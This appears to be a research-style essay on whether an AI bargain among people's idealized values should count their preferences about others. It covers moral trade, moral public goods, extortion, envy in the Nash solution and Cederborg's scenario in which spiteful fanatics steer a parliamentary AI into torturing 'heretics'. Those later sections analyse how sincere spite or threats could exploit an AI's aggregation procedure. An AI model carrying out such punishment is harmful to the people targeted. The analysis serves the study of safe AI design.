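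Impartial kindness doesn't have this effect. Suppose that *n* people each give their own welfare a weight of 1 and everyone else's a smaller weight *w*. When a planner adds up their preferences, each person's welfare appears once at full weight and *n* − 1 times at weight *w*, so the total is

[1 + (*n* − 1)*w*] × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ),

where *u*₁ is the first person's welfare, and so on. The score of every option goes up by the same factor, and the ranking of the options stays the same. (If only some people are kind in this way, their own welfare ends up with slightly less weight than other people's, because they add to everyone's count except their own.)

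Impartial concern makes a difference for beings whose own preferences are not included in the sum. If *n* people each give weight *w* to an animal's welfare, that welfare gets a total weight of *n* × *w* instead of zero. Excluding impartial concern would therefore remove the only weight the animal had, while doing little to make the count among people more equal.

Harsanyi's original reason for excluding malicious preferences does not apply to kind ones, since goodwill towards a person can easily extend to helping them help somebody else. He at first counted people's concern for family and friends among the preferences to be satisfied, but by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

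Dworkin would also have ignored people's preferences about their own lives when those preferences rest on views about others. An ascetic, for example, might consume little so that others can have more. If the planner ignores her reason, her way of life looks like a mistake, and pushing her to consume more looks like an improvement. Chang rejects this result as illiberal. He would count moral views where they shape how people want to live themselves, and exclude them only where they concern how others should live. On his account, Miriam's moral objection to simulated pleasure is a good reason to keep *her* out of the simulator.

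### Can exclusion make everyone worse off?

Chang was responding to an argument against any such exclusion. *Welfarism* is the view that a society should judge policies only by how well off they leave each person. A welfarist may give extra weight to the badly off but ignores where people's satisfaction comes from. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argued that using any other standard will sometimes mean choosing a policy that makes everybody worse off.

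An example from Sen, which Chang retells, shows why someone might reject welfarism. In one society, the government taxes a rich man to help a poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer man enjoy torturing the rich one. Suppose each man is as well off in the second society as in the first. A welfarist must call the two societies equally good. Anyone who thinks the first is better is taking into account the source of the poorer man's satisfaction.

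Kaplow and Shavell's argument turns this judgment against itself. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, give a version that needs almost no mathematics. Applied to Sen's two societies, it runs as follows:

1. Both men are equally well off under the tax and under the torture, but the theory prefers the tax because it is fairer.
2. Now give each man one extra penny in the society with torture. If fairness has any real weight, a penny each cannot outweigh it, so the theory still prefers the tax.
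3. Both men are now better off with the torture, by a penny, so the theory has chosen what both of them like less.

The second step assumes *continuity*, which here means that a small enough gain in welfare never outweighs a definite loss of fairness. A theory that ignores external preferences is open to the same argument, since it gives those preferences less weight than the people who hold them do. In Sen's case of Prude and Lewd, for example, counting only personal preferences gives the book to Lewd, although both men would rather Prude read it.

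Chang accepts the proof but denies that a sensible theory of fairness must satisfy its assumptions. He argues that fairness settles conflicts, and there is no conflict when everyone prefers the same thing, so he gives unanimous preferences priority. His procedure first finds the best outcome by personal preferences alone and treats it as something each person is entitled to. If everybody prefers some other outcome once their external preferences count, they may give up that entitlement and move to it. If even one person would lose by the move, external preferences are excluded again. Following the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, Chang adds that excluding a preference denies only that other people owe its holder satisfaction of it, even if that satisfaction would be good for the holder.

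In the valley, this procedure would first give Tomas the simulator. It would then move Miriam into it, since both of them prefer that. But suppose a third neighbour, Ines, would lose one penny if Miriam went in, because Miriam would have less time to help mend a fence. Unanimity fails, external preferences no longer count, and Tomas keeps the simulator. If Ines gained a penny instead, Miriam would go in. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that such a trivial change should alter the whole basis of a decision. Chang answers that the two cases differ in kind, because satisfying the others' external preferences would impose a loss, however small, on someone only in the first. He also allows that a society might accept less than complete unanimity.

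A second objection concerns options that nobody will choose. Kaplow and Shavell describe three possible regimes:

- In regime A, Bill is very rich and everyone else is close to starving, but nobody violates any rights.
- In regime B, a trivial violation of Bill's rights costs him a cent, and everyone else is much better off.
- In regime C, nobody violates any rights, Bill is far poorer than in A, and the others do better than in A but worse than in B.

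As Kaplow and Shavell read Chang, A beats B because Bill can insist on his right, B beats C because everybody prefers it, and C beats A because it produces more welfare. If only A and B are available, Chang's theory selects A. If C is also available, the theory selects B, although nobody chooses C. Kaplow and Shavell call this position absurd. Their assumption of *independence* requires that the better of two regimes remain better whatever other regimes are available.

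The objection is serious for a theory of which society is morally best. It is less damaging to a bargain, where an outcome that nobody chooses often matters. In the land division, what one party could hold without a deal changed the Nash solution, although neither party wanted talks to fail. Chang's entitlements play a similar role. A bargain could use personal preferences to set the starting point and then let people trade on everything they care about. That would avoid Kaplow and Shavell's result, but the starting point and the list of available options would influence the outcome.

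The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden later joined Chang in a narrower criticism. They accepted the result for a single society with one set of preferences, but argued that welfarism in the usual sense also requires the same rule to apply to every possible set of preferences. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed that this broader claim needs extra assumptions, but said they had never needed it. An AI acting for the people alive at one time would face one set of idealized preferences, so the narrower result is the relevant one.

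Kaplow and Shavell also object directly to excluding external preferences. If an external preference is any preference about other people, then love of one's children and the wish to relieve a stranger's distress both count. Even the enjoyment of opera, sport or conversation depends on what other people do. Disapproval of wrongdoing is a negative attitude towards others, but the prospect of it deters bad behaviour. If society should censor only some of these preferences, somebody needs a standard for choosing which. Exclusion can also backfire. A planner who ignores a sadist's pleasures will judge him worse off than he is, and if the planner favours the badly off, the sadist will receive extra resources that he can spend on sadism.

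Their own approach is to count every preference and address the harmful ones in other ways, such as raising children to condemn cruelty. This is somewhat persuasive as advice for a society whose members can still change. It is less useful for a bargain among idealized values, which uses the wishes people have at the end of reflection. If some people were still cruel by then, there would be no later stage at which to educate them.

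### The case for counting them in an AI bargain

In the Arbital comment where he questioned CEV's limit to living people, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wrote that people's preferences about the world are the "really important" ones from the viewpoint of an altruist who adds up what is good for everyone. Happy, normal lives may take up only a small part of what an advanced civilization could produce. If everyone's personal wants used 1% of the available resources, a bargain that counted only those wants would not determine how to use the other 99%, unless some people's appetites for themselves had no limit.

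Full exclusion would also affect people very unevenly. Suppose Miriam divides 100 points among the things she cares about, giving 5 to her house and garden and 95 to the welfare of animals and other people. Tomas gives 90 points to his own life and 10 to everything else. Exclusion discards nearly all of what Miriam wants and very little of what Tomas wants. The Nash solution would not shrink her share of the valley's personal goods, since it does not depend on the scale used to measure each person's gains. It would give full weight to her wish for a larger garden, even though she hardly cares about it. She might use her share to help others afterwards, but she would have had no influence over what Tomas does in his sheds.

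The animals would fare worse than Miriam, because only people's concern protects them under CEV. Suppose cramped sheds save Tomas one hour of work a year and everybody else in the valley abhors them. If only personal preferences count, nothing counts against that hour, and the sheds stay. The expectation on Arbital that a committed minority could protect animals under CEV therefore assumes that external preferences count.

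A defender of exclusion could reply that animals matter in their own right, and that a fair procedure would count their welfare directly instead of relying on human sympathy. That would protect animals more securely, but the designers would have to decide in advance whose welfare matters, which CEV leaves to people's extrapolated judgment. Arbital opposes giving mammals a place of their own partly because the designers could be wrong and their mistake would be hard to undo. The same problem would arise for any artificial minds people might create later.

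Excluding every external preference is therefore hard to defend in a bargain among idealized values. It would leave the people who ask least for themselves with little say, and remove the only protection that some beings have. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice avoids both results, and his reason for it doesn't require treating kindness as a form of cheating. But it would leave much of the original problem unsolved, because meddlesome preferences like Miriam's aren't malicious. She thinks she is doing Tomas a favour when she tries to get him out of his simulator.

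## When do preferences about others create gains from trade?

If Miriam can compensate Tomas, she doesn't need to persuade or overrule him. Suppose again that cramped sheds save Tomas one hour of work a year, and that Miriam would work ten hours a year to see the animals better housed. If she works five hours on his land in return for roomy sheds, Tomas gains four hours overall, and Miriam gets what she wanted for half the hours she was willing to work. A procedure that counted only personal preferences would miss this deal, because the sheds don't affect Miriam's own life.

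In a *moral trade*, neither side needs to be paid, because each thinks the deal makes the world better by its own moral view. The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she worries about animal suffering. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat mostly because it is convenient, but he gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty charities. She had been giving about $100 a year and would not have given 1% for that cause alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul makes what he considers a small sacrifice, and in return Victoria sends several hundred dollars a year to poor people.

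Ord's condition for such a trade is that some available option is better by both moral views than the default, which is what the parties would do without a deal. The views may even be opposed on the issue at hand. In another of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two gifts as worth only a net $500 to their own side. Both should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

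Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both parties. For example, two people might achieve more by working together on one project, but each slightly prefers working alone to joining the other's project. Ord suggests that they flip a coin to choose the project, or that the person whose project is chosen redirect some charitable donations to the other's favourite cause.

All these deals need somebody who cares what another person does. If Paul cared only about his own life, Victoria could still get him to give up meat, but she would have to offer money or labour because her donations to the poor would be worth nothing to him. Ord calls this a "mixed" moral trade, and it fits his formal definition of moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". If Victoria had no external preferences either, they would have no reason to bargain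 over his diet or her donations. Someone without external preferences can still agree to change their own conduct in exchange for something they want, but has no reason to bargain for changes in anyone else's.

Meddlesome preferences can enter a trade in the same way. Miriam might offer Tomas a strip of land if he spends one day a week outside his simulator, and nobody would have to judge whether her wish deserved respect. Tomas can refuse because the default lets him decide how to use his simulator. If the default gave Miriam a veto over that use, he would have to offer her something in return for permission.

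### Obstacles to moral trade

Victoria and Paul can't watch each other's meals or bank accounts. Ord suggests that people in their position ask for receipts, or put money in escrow that they would lose if they cheated. If the deal lasts long enough, the prospect of losing it also gives them both a reason to keep their word.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the deal. Paul might have become a vegetarian that year anyway, in which case Victoria gained nothing from the deal. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. People buying groceries rarely have this problem, because the shop wouldn't have given them the food for free. Contract law doesn't help, and the uncertainty grows the longer a deal runs.

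Paying people to stop doing something can also encourage others to start. In Ord's example, a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it only so that vegetarians will offer him money to quit. Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that they could make trade worse than no trade, because people who thought their offers did harm overall would stop making them. This argument is weaker against someone who has committed in advance to do the harm unless others pay.

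Advanced AI might remove some of these obstacles. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts fully enforceable and bargaining very easy. An AI that could work out people's idealized values might also be able to estimate what they would have done without a deal.

However, Ord notes that a moral trade can make the world worse according to the moral views of people outside it, though he expects the benefits to outweigh this if people of all views trade. The problem matters more in a bargain among everyone, because a swap between two people is a Pareto improvement only if nobody else opposes it, and counting external preferences gives many more people grounds to object.

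Surveys suggest that many people would trade. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 for a cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposite cause. Both could instead give to a charity they liked. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86% accepted the deal, and when they were pro-choice and pro-life, 73% did. Pelc then surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, with the money going to public parks, and 83% accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates. In the first survey, 27% of those offered the partisan deal named distrust of the other person as their main concern, while only 4% said they would be betraying their beliefs. For the deal on reproductive rights, 12% said they would be.

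No real money changed hands, so these figures probably overstate how many people would go through with a deal. The respondents also gave up only a donation that an opponent would have cancelled. A deal that required them to take part in something they thought wrong would be a harder test.

### Hybrid goods and linear values

Pelc also compares moral trade with trade in commodities. If one person likes raspberries and another likes blueberries, each has reason to be glad that their tastes differ, because they can swap. Victoria, however, would rather Paul cared about animals than have to compensate him for acting as if he did. Pelc therefore reserves the term "moral trade" for cases where people have preferences about what others do. On this account, a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days are making an ordinary trade, since neither minds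 how the other worships. Ord's wording seems to count such swaps as moral trade.

Moral disagreement thus makes trade possible, but the disagreement itself isn't good for the people who trade. It allows the most deals when people care about different issues. Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares about one moral rule and is indifferent to everyone else's. Without transaction costs, they could all agree to follow each other's rules, and everyone would comply with each rule just as they would under a moral consensus. Fewer such deals are possible when opinions on many issues line up along one political divide.

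Preferences about others can create gains from trade when they concern rules that people can follow at the same time, such as avoiding meat and avoiding proprietary software. Land and energy are different, because using them for one purpose usually leaves less for another. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use according to one view is mostly worthless according to the other. For example, some people might value only bliss, and others mainly wisdom. A society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise could come close to what each group wants, which makes it a *hybrid good*.

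Suppose two parties each control one galaxy and see no value in what the other would do with theirs. Without a deal, each gets 1 unit of value. If they devote both galaxies to a hybrid that achieves a fraction *h* of the possible value on each view, each gets 2*h*. They gain if *h* is above one half, and at *h* = 0.9 each gets 1.8 units. But even a perfect hybrid only doubles what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is nearly ideal on 100 views at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

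Trade is easier when limited resources can satisfy one of the parties. If most people would be content with a pleasant civilization in the Milky Way, they lose little by leaving distant galaxies to a minority who want to create as much happiness as possible. A value is *linear* in resources if doubling the resources always doubles the value. Two parties with linear values always want more galaxies, and if they want different things done with the same kinds of galaxy, they gain nothing by swapping. They could still gain by using galaxies in a way that partly serves both views, but if each view's best use is very specific, any such mixture will probably be poor by both.

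Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but favour different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other, but each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob.

Linear values are unusual today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think they may become common. Reflection could lead people to adopt them, and very rich people who have satisfied their other wants will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they still want more of. This need not be altruistic, since someone might want to collect galaxies. The timing of a bargain would therefore matter, because many people bargaining before they became rich might be satisfied with goods they soon have enough of, whereas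 the same people bargaining later would compete for every galaxy. Some trade would still be possible then, because parties could differ about risk, how soon they want things, or which parts of space they value.

### Moral public goods

Linear values permit very large gains from trade if people share even a faint preference. A *moral public good* is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want to exist for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Christiano named the idea, but the economist Milton Friedman had described it in 1962, when he observed that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did.

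*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, presents a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", something everyone values, perhaps civilizations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and both values are linear in the number of galaxies.

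If one galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to each person, someone who switches alone gives up 1,000 and gets 1, so without a deal nobody switches. But if all million switch together, each gives up 1,000 and gets 1,000,000, a thousandfold gain by their own standards. In general, switching together benefits the people who switch only if their number exceeds the ratio between the two values. They all give up something private for something that each of them wants a little, whereas Victoria and Paul exchange different concessions.

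This entire gain comes from preferences about other galaxies that nobody expects to visit, so a procedure that excluded external preferences would discard it. Christiano's point that such preferences could determine how an advanced civilization uses most of its resources therefore holds even for rather selfish people, provided they can coordinate.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work through a case in which people have ordinary needs. Person *i* has the utility function

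*u*ᵢ = √*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x*ᵢ is the person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y*ᵢ is their spending on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics adds less than the one before. There are 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them, and the article compares three ways in which they might decide how to spend it.

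| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion less $400 | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The figures follow from comparing what one more dollar adds in each use:

1. A dollar of self-simulations always adds 0.025. A dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 once a person has spent $400. Beyond that point, an uncoordinated person buys only self-simulations.
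2. With coordination, each dollar that one person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from everyone else. It therefore adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, which is twice what self-simulations offer.
3. Basics now beat consensium only up to $100 a person, so each person spends $100 on basics and the remaining $9,900 on consensium.

Each person's utility rises from 260 without coordination to 505 with it. This gain is much smaller than in the galaxy example because people here value self-simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, and the population is only twice that number, 10 billion. The article tentatively describes ratios of a few thousand or a few million as quite plausible and ratios of a few billion as somewhat plausible. Nobody has measured these ratios, and the size of the gain depends directly on them.

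Coordination is difficult because everyone would like the others to contribute. In the galaxy example, an owner who keeps a galaxy while the rest switch gets 999,999 from consensium and 1,000 from private use, 999 more than by switching too. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this *free-rider problem*, but they became sceptical. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses. If only 90% must sign, each person has a reason to do so only if their signature is likely to decide whether the contract takes effect.

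They modelled such a contract, in which each signatory pays $1 towards the shared good if at least 90% sign. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a private dollar, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.1%, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though success would still give each signatory a benefit worth $900 for $1. People might even change their values to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. The authors therefore prefer a government that can tax people for shared goods, with power spread widely among the voters.

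An AI that carried out a single bargain for everybody could play a similar role. If the bargain requires everyone's consent, as in the basic model, a holdout can't benefit from consensium that the others produce, but each person has a veto. If the others could go ahead without the holdout, the consensium they produced would become part of the holdout's disagreement point, and people would again be tempted to stay out.

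The article also considers parties who can't communicate. In *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an agent treats her own choice as evidence of what many similar agents elsewhere will choose. If she keeps her galaxy for herself, she should expect them to do the same, so she can't count on benefiting from their cooperation without cooperating herself. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and the article's authors disagree about how large the effect would be.

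Not every kind of preference produces the large gains:

- *Fixed shares.* Some people may spend a constant fraction of their wealth on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. Coordination then makes no difference to their spending. People today behave somewhat like this, as they rarely give much more after learning that charities are more effective than they thought.
- *Wants that stop suddenly.* Suppose each person needs one unit of private goods and gets nothing from more. With 10,000 units in total, a single ruler would spend 1 unit privately and 9,999 on the shared good. A thousand people who valued the shared good too weakly to give up any private needs for it would spend only 9,000 on it, even with perfect coordination.
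- *Diminishing returns without coordination.* A single ruler's private wants are easier to satisfy than those of many people, so spreading wealth can reduce spending on shared goods unless people can also coordinate.

People have nothing to trade if they agree fully, and no shared good to fund if they disagree completely. Even when they do share a good, some may prefer to fund a narrower one. Suppose a billion nationalists among 10 billion people value a dollar of benefit to their nation at one cent of private spending, and a dollar of consensium at a hundredth of a cent. If every nationalist gives a dollar to the nation, the total is worth $10 million to each of them. If all 10 billion people give a dollar to consensium, the total is worth only $1 million to each nationalist, so the nationalists will fund their nation instead.

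Some shared goods might be terrible by other people's standards. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor mention excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which many people might want a little. They don't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. But a faint wish to punish can lead to vast spending by the same arithmetic as a faint wish to help.

### Threats

If Tomas knows how much Miriam cares about animals, he can sell her better treatment for them, but he can also threaten to treat them worse. Suppose he and Miriam would each hold 50 of the valley's 100 hectares without a deal. Tomas now commits himself to filling his land with miserable animals unless she gives him more of it. Carrying out the threat would cost him the equivalent of 2 hectares and cost her the equivalent of 30, so their disagreement point falls from 50 each to 48 for Tomas and 20 for Miriam.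 If Tomas receives *x* hectares, the Nash solution maximizes

(*x* − 48) × (80 − *x*),

which gives Tomas 64 hectares and Miriam 36. He has gained 14 hectares without building a single shed. If the procedure ignored Miriam's concern for the animals, her disagreement point would remain at 50, and the solution would give Tomas 49. His threat would have cost him a hectare.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Both parties do better if Miriam pays than if Tomas carries out the threat, just as both do better if a sale goes through. The Nash solution therefore treats the two the same way unless we first rule that a threat may not set the disagreement point.

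Moorhouse and MacAskill regard threats as a serious danger to their hopes for trade. People may lose most of their resources to threats even if nobody carries one out, and those with the best moral views may be the least inclined to threaten others in return. Carried-out threats would be worse. *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which they consume 1% of all resources. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls only from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If bad things count 100 times as much, the value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than no future at all.

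They ask whether trade would lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have, if at least a small minority of people hold the correct moral view and act on it. Their conclusions therefore depend on which view is correct. A view is *bounded* if it puts a ceiling on the value of the future that no amount of resources can raise. On some bounded views, the ceiling applies to good and bad things together, so extra good can make up for some bad. On others, it applies to the good alone, and once the future reaches it, nothing can compensate for further harm.

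| Correct moral view | If some threats are carried out | If threats can be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, good and bad taken together, bad not much weightier | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded, good and bad taken together, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, good and bad taken separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than nothing | Likely |
| Unbounded, bad not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Trade alone probably falls short |
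| Unbounded, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Trade alone probably falls short |

Preventing threats is thus enough for the bounded views to do well, but the unbounded ones still face competition over every galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats deserves a major effort, even at considerable sacrifice, and that a small fraction of resources should go to easily satisfied views. They say they have not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. Nobody knows how often parties would threaten one another or carry the threats out, so the table is best read as a guide to which assumptions matter.

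A ban on threats would need a clear definition of a threat. Many legal systems punish threats of violence and blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that no existing law excludes every threat that could destroy something of value, which suggests that an objective line is hard to draw. Miriam's payment to Tomas for closing his cramped sheds is a trade if he wanted them anyway because they saved him an hour's work, but it is extortion if he planned them only so that she would pay. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what he would have done if she had not cared, which is the kind of fact that Ord thought traders would struggle to establish. An AI that understood Tomas well could perhaps expose a bluff, but he would not be bluffing if he truly wanted Miriam to suffer.

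## How can spite or envy win a larger share of a bargain?

Sincere hostility can win a party a larger share even when nobody makes a threat. The Nash solution gives an envious party more than a contented one. If the disagreement point also leaves a spiteful party some chance to hurt the others, a small minority can claim far more than its proportional share.

### Envy and the Nash solution

Suppose the river shifts its course and leaves a new field between Miriam's land and Tomas's. Neither may use it until they agree how to divide it. Miriam cares only about her own part. Tomas wants land too, but he also minds what Miriam gets. Each square metre for her costs him *b* times what a square metre of his own is worth to him. If he receives a share *x* of the field, he scores *x* − *b*(1 − *x*) and she scores 1 − *x*. If talks fail, neither gets any land and both score 0. The Nash solution therefore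 maximizes

[*x* − *b*(1 − *x*)] × (1 − *x*).

The answer takes three steps:

1. Tomas scores 0 when *x* = *b*/(1 + *b*). This is the smallest share he would accept, because with any less he would rather leave the field idle.
2. Miriam scores 0 when *x* = 1 and Tomas has the whole field.
3. The product is 0 at both of these points and rises and falls symmetrically between them, so it peaks halfway. Tomas's share is (1 + 2*b*)/(2(1 + *b*)).

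| *b* | Smallest share Tomas would accept | Share he receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Envy thus raises Tomas's share in the same way as land he would keep without a deal. In the earlier division of 100 hectares, a party who would keep 20 hectares without a deal ended up with 60. Tomas would keep nothing here, but he likes that a failed deal would also leave Miriam with nothing. She has to compensate him for giving that up before they split the rest equally. At *b* = 0.5, he gets one third of the field as compensation and then half of the remaining two thirds.

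Now suppose Tomas is fond of Miriam and values each square metre she gets half as much as one of his own. Then *b* is −0.5, and the formula gives him none of the field. His score is 0.5 + 0.5*x*, so the product is 0.5(1 − *x*²), which is largest when *x* is 0. Tomas still benefits, because he is glad that Miriam has the field, and his score rises from 0 to 0.5. But an equal split would have given him a score of 0.75, and he would have got that split if he had hidden his affection or if the procedure had counted only personal preferences.

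The Nash solution favors envious people over kind ones because it depends on how much people gain by their own values, not on how much they receive. If Tomas is kind, he counts Miriam's land as part of his own gain, so he can end up with less land himself. If he is envious, he counts her land as a loss and needs more of his own to make up for it. An AI that knew people's idealized values could stop Tomas from faking envy, but he would still get a larger share if his envy were sincere.

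Envy wins a larger share only if the other party is less envious. If Miriam and Tomas both had *b* = 0.5, they would split the field equally, and each would gain 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would gain without envy. If both had *b* = 1, one's gain would be the other's loss, so no division would make both better off than if the field lay idle.

Tomas need not be malicious to get his bonus. A *positional good* is one whose value depends on how much of it other people have, such as the largest house in the valley. His score can also be written as

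(1 − *b*)*x* + *b*[*x* − (1 − *x*)],

where the square brackets hold his lead over Miriam. At *b* = 0.5, he cares equally about how much land he gets and how far ahead of her he is. The arithmetic is the same whether he resents Miriam or simply enjoys the prestige of owning more.

Nash's own conditions for a good solution don't rule this out. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four:

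- Changing the scale on which someone measures their utility makes no difference to the result.
- No available alternative is a Pareto improvement on the result.
- Parties with the same utility function and the same disagreement utility end up with equal utility.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway makes no difference.

The condition about equal treatment doesn't help Miriam, since she and an envious Tomas have different utility functions. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the condition about scales to argue that bargaining resists fanaticism, and it does stop Tomas from winning land by caring ten times as much about everything. But *b* is the weight of one of his concerns relative to another, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

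His envy also doesn't affect what Miriam would keep without his consent. If each of them already owned half the field, any transfer would make her worse off and she would refuse it. An envious party can win extra only from the gains that a deal creates, so the choice of disagreement point determines how much extra he can win. That choice matters even more for a spiteful party.

### A few fanatics in a parliament

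According to *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, the imaginary random vote in the parliamentary model encourages compromise because any option with votes appears to have a chance of winning. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be dangerous to give a very capable AI, examined what happens when the delegates represent everyone alive instead of one person's moral theories.

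The thought experiment in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and that each person's delegate represents them faithfully. The delegates vote once on what kind of AI to build next.

1. A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic and that the AI ought to hurt heretics as much as possible. This is a sincere moral conviction, so a ban on tactical threats would not touch it.
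2. All the delegates believe that a random draw will settle the vote. If the fanatics vote for the maximum punishment, it seems to have a small chance of happening.
3. The fanatics would rather have a large chance of a lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum one. They offer to vote for the lesser punishment if most of the heretics do the same.
4. The heretics' delegates consider a small chance of the maximum punishment worse than a large chance of the lesser one, so they accept.
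5. Nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment. It wins, and the AI carries it out.

The heretics accept a punishment to avoid a risk that exists only in their delegates' beliefs, because nobody ever holds the draw. The real rule is that the most votes win, so the heretics would have won if they had ignored the fanatics and voted together for a future they liked.

Both sides agree because each expects a better result with a deal. Suppose one person in 100 is a fanatic, and without a deal there is a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment. The heretics score a good future at 1, the lesser punishment at −5 and the maximum punishment at −1,000. They expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 without a deal and −5 with one. If the fanatic scores the same outcomes at 0, 10 and 100, he expects 1 without a deal and 10 with one.

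The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

Cederborg has also described milder versions. In one, some heretics agree to convert, and the fanatics spare them in return for votes that help pass the punishment of those who refuse. In another, a man who wants everyone else punished accepts extra influence over distant galaxies instead. Nobody suffers, but the crueller the punishment he wanted, the more influence he gets.

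Cederborg also compares two animal-rights activists who sound alike in public. One wants animals not to suffer, while the other wants to punish people who keep eating meat once they know the facts. The second has much more influence in this parliament, because meat-eaters would give up a lot to avoid what he would do if his vote were drawn.

Dropping the imaginary draw would remove this leverage, but Cederborg points out that it would also let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

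### How much a spiteful minority can demand

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky restated the problem with simple numbers. He uses the term *negative skew* for cases where a unit of resources can do a party far more harm than good. Suppose an ally can use all the resources to create a future worth 1 to the majority, while an enemy can use them to create one worth −100. If 1% of the population sincerely wants the second future, a random draw gives the majority an expected

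0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The spiteful 1% can, in Yudkowsky's words, "steal the entire future" by demanding that all resources go to their own projects in return for not hurting anyone. The majority would do slightly better by agreeing, because a future worth nothing to them is still better than one in which people are hurt.

More generally, suppose a fraction *p* of people is spiteful and can do *k* times as much harm as others can do good. The majority then expects (1 − *p*) − *pk* from the draw, so it would give up as much as *p*(1 + *k*) of an ideal future to avoid it. With *k* = 100, each spiteful person can demand as much as 101 people who only wanted their own share.

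What the majority would accept is not necessarily what the Nash solution would impose. Suppose one of 100 people is spiteful, and the other 99 agree about what a good future looks like. They and he score three uses of all the resources as follows, with proportional scores for smaller amounts:

| | Each of the 99 | The spiteful person |
|---|---|---|
| A good future for the 99 | 1 | 0 |
| The spiteful person's own projects | 0 | 1 |
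| Tormenting the 99 | −100 | 10 |

With a random draw as the disagreement point, each of the 99 starts from −0.01 and the spiteful person from 0.1. If a share *y* of the resources goes to the good future and the rest to his projects, the Nash solution maximizes

(*y* + 0.01)⁹⁹ × (0.9 − *y*).

The product is largest at *y* ≈ 0.89, so he gets about 11% of the resources. Without his wish to torment people, he would get 1%. If the procedure treated the 99 as a single party, their gain would enter the product only once and he would get more than half.

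A spiteful bargainer can trade his restraint for concessions only because he wants something besides the others' misery. If his score for every outcome were the exact opposite of theirs, any gain for them would be a loss for him, and no deal could improve on the draw for both sides.

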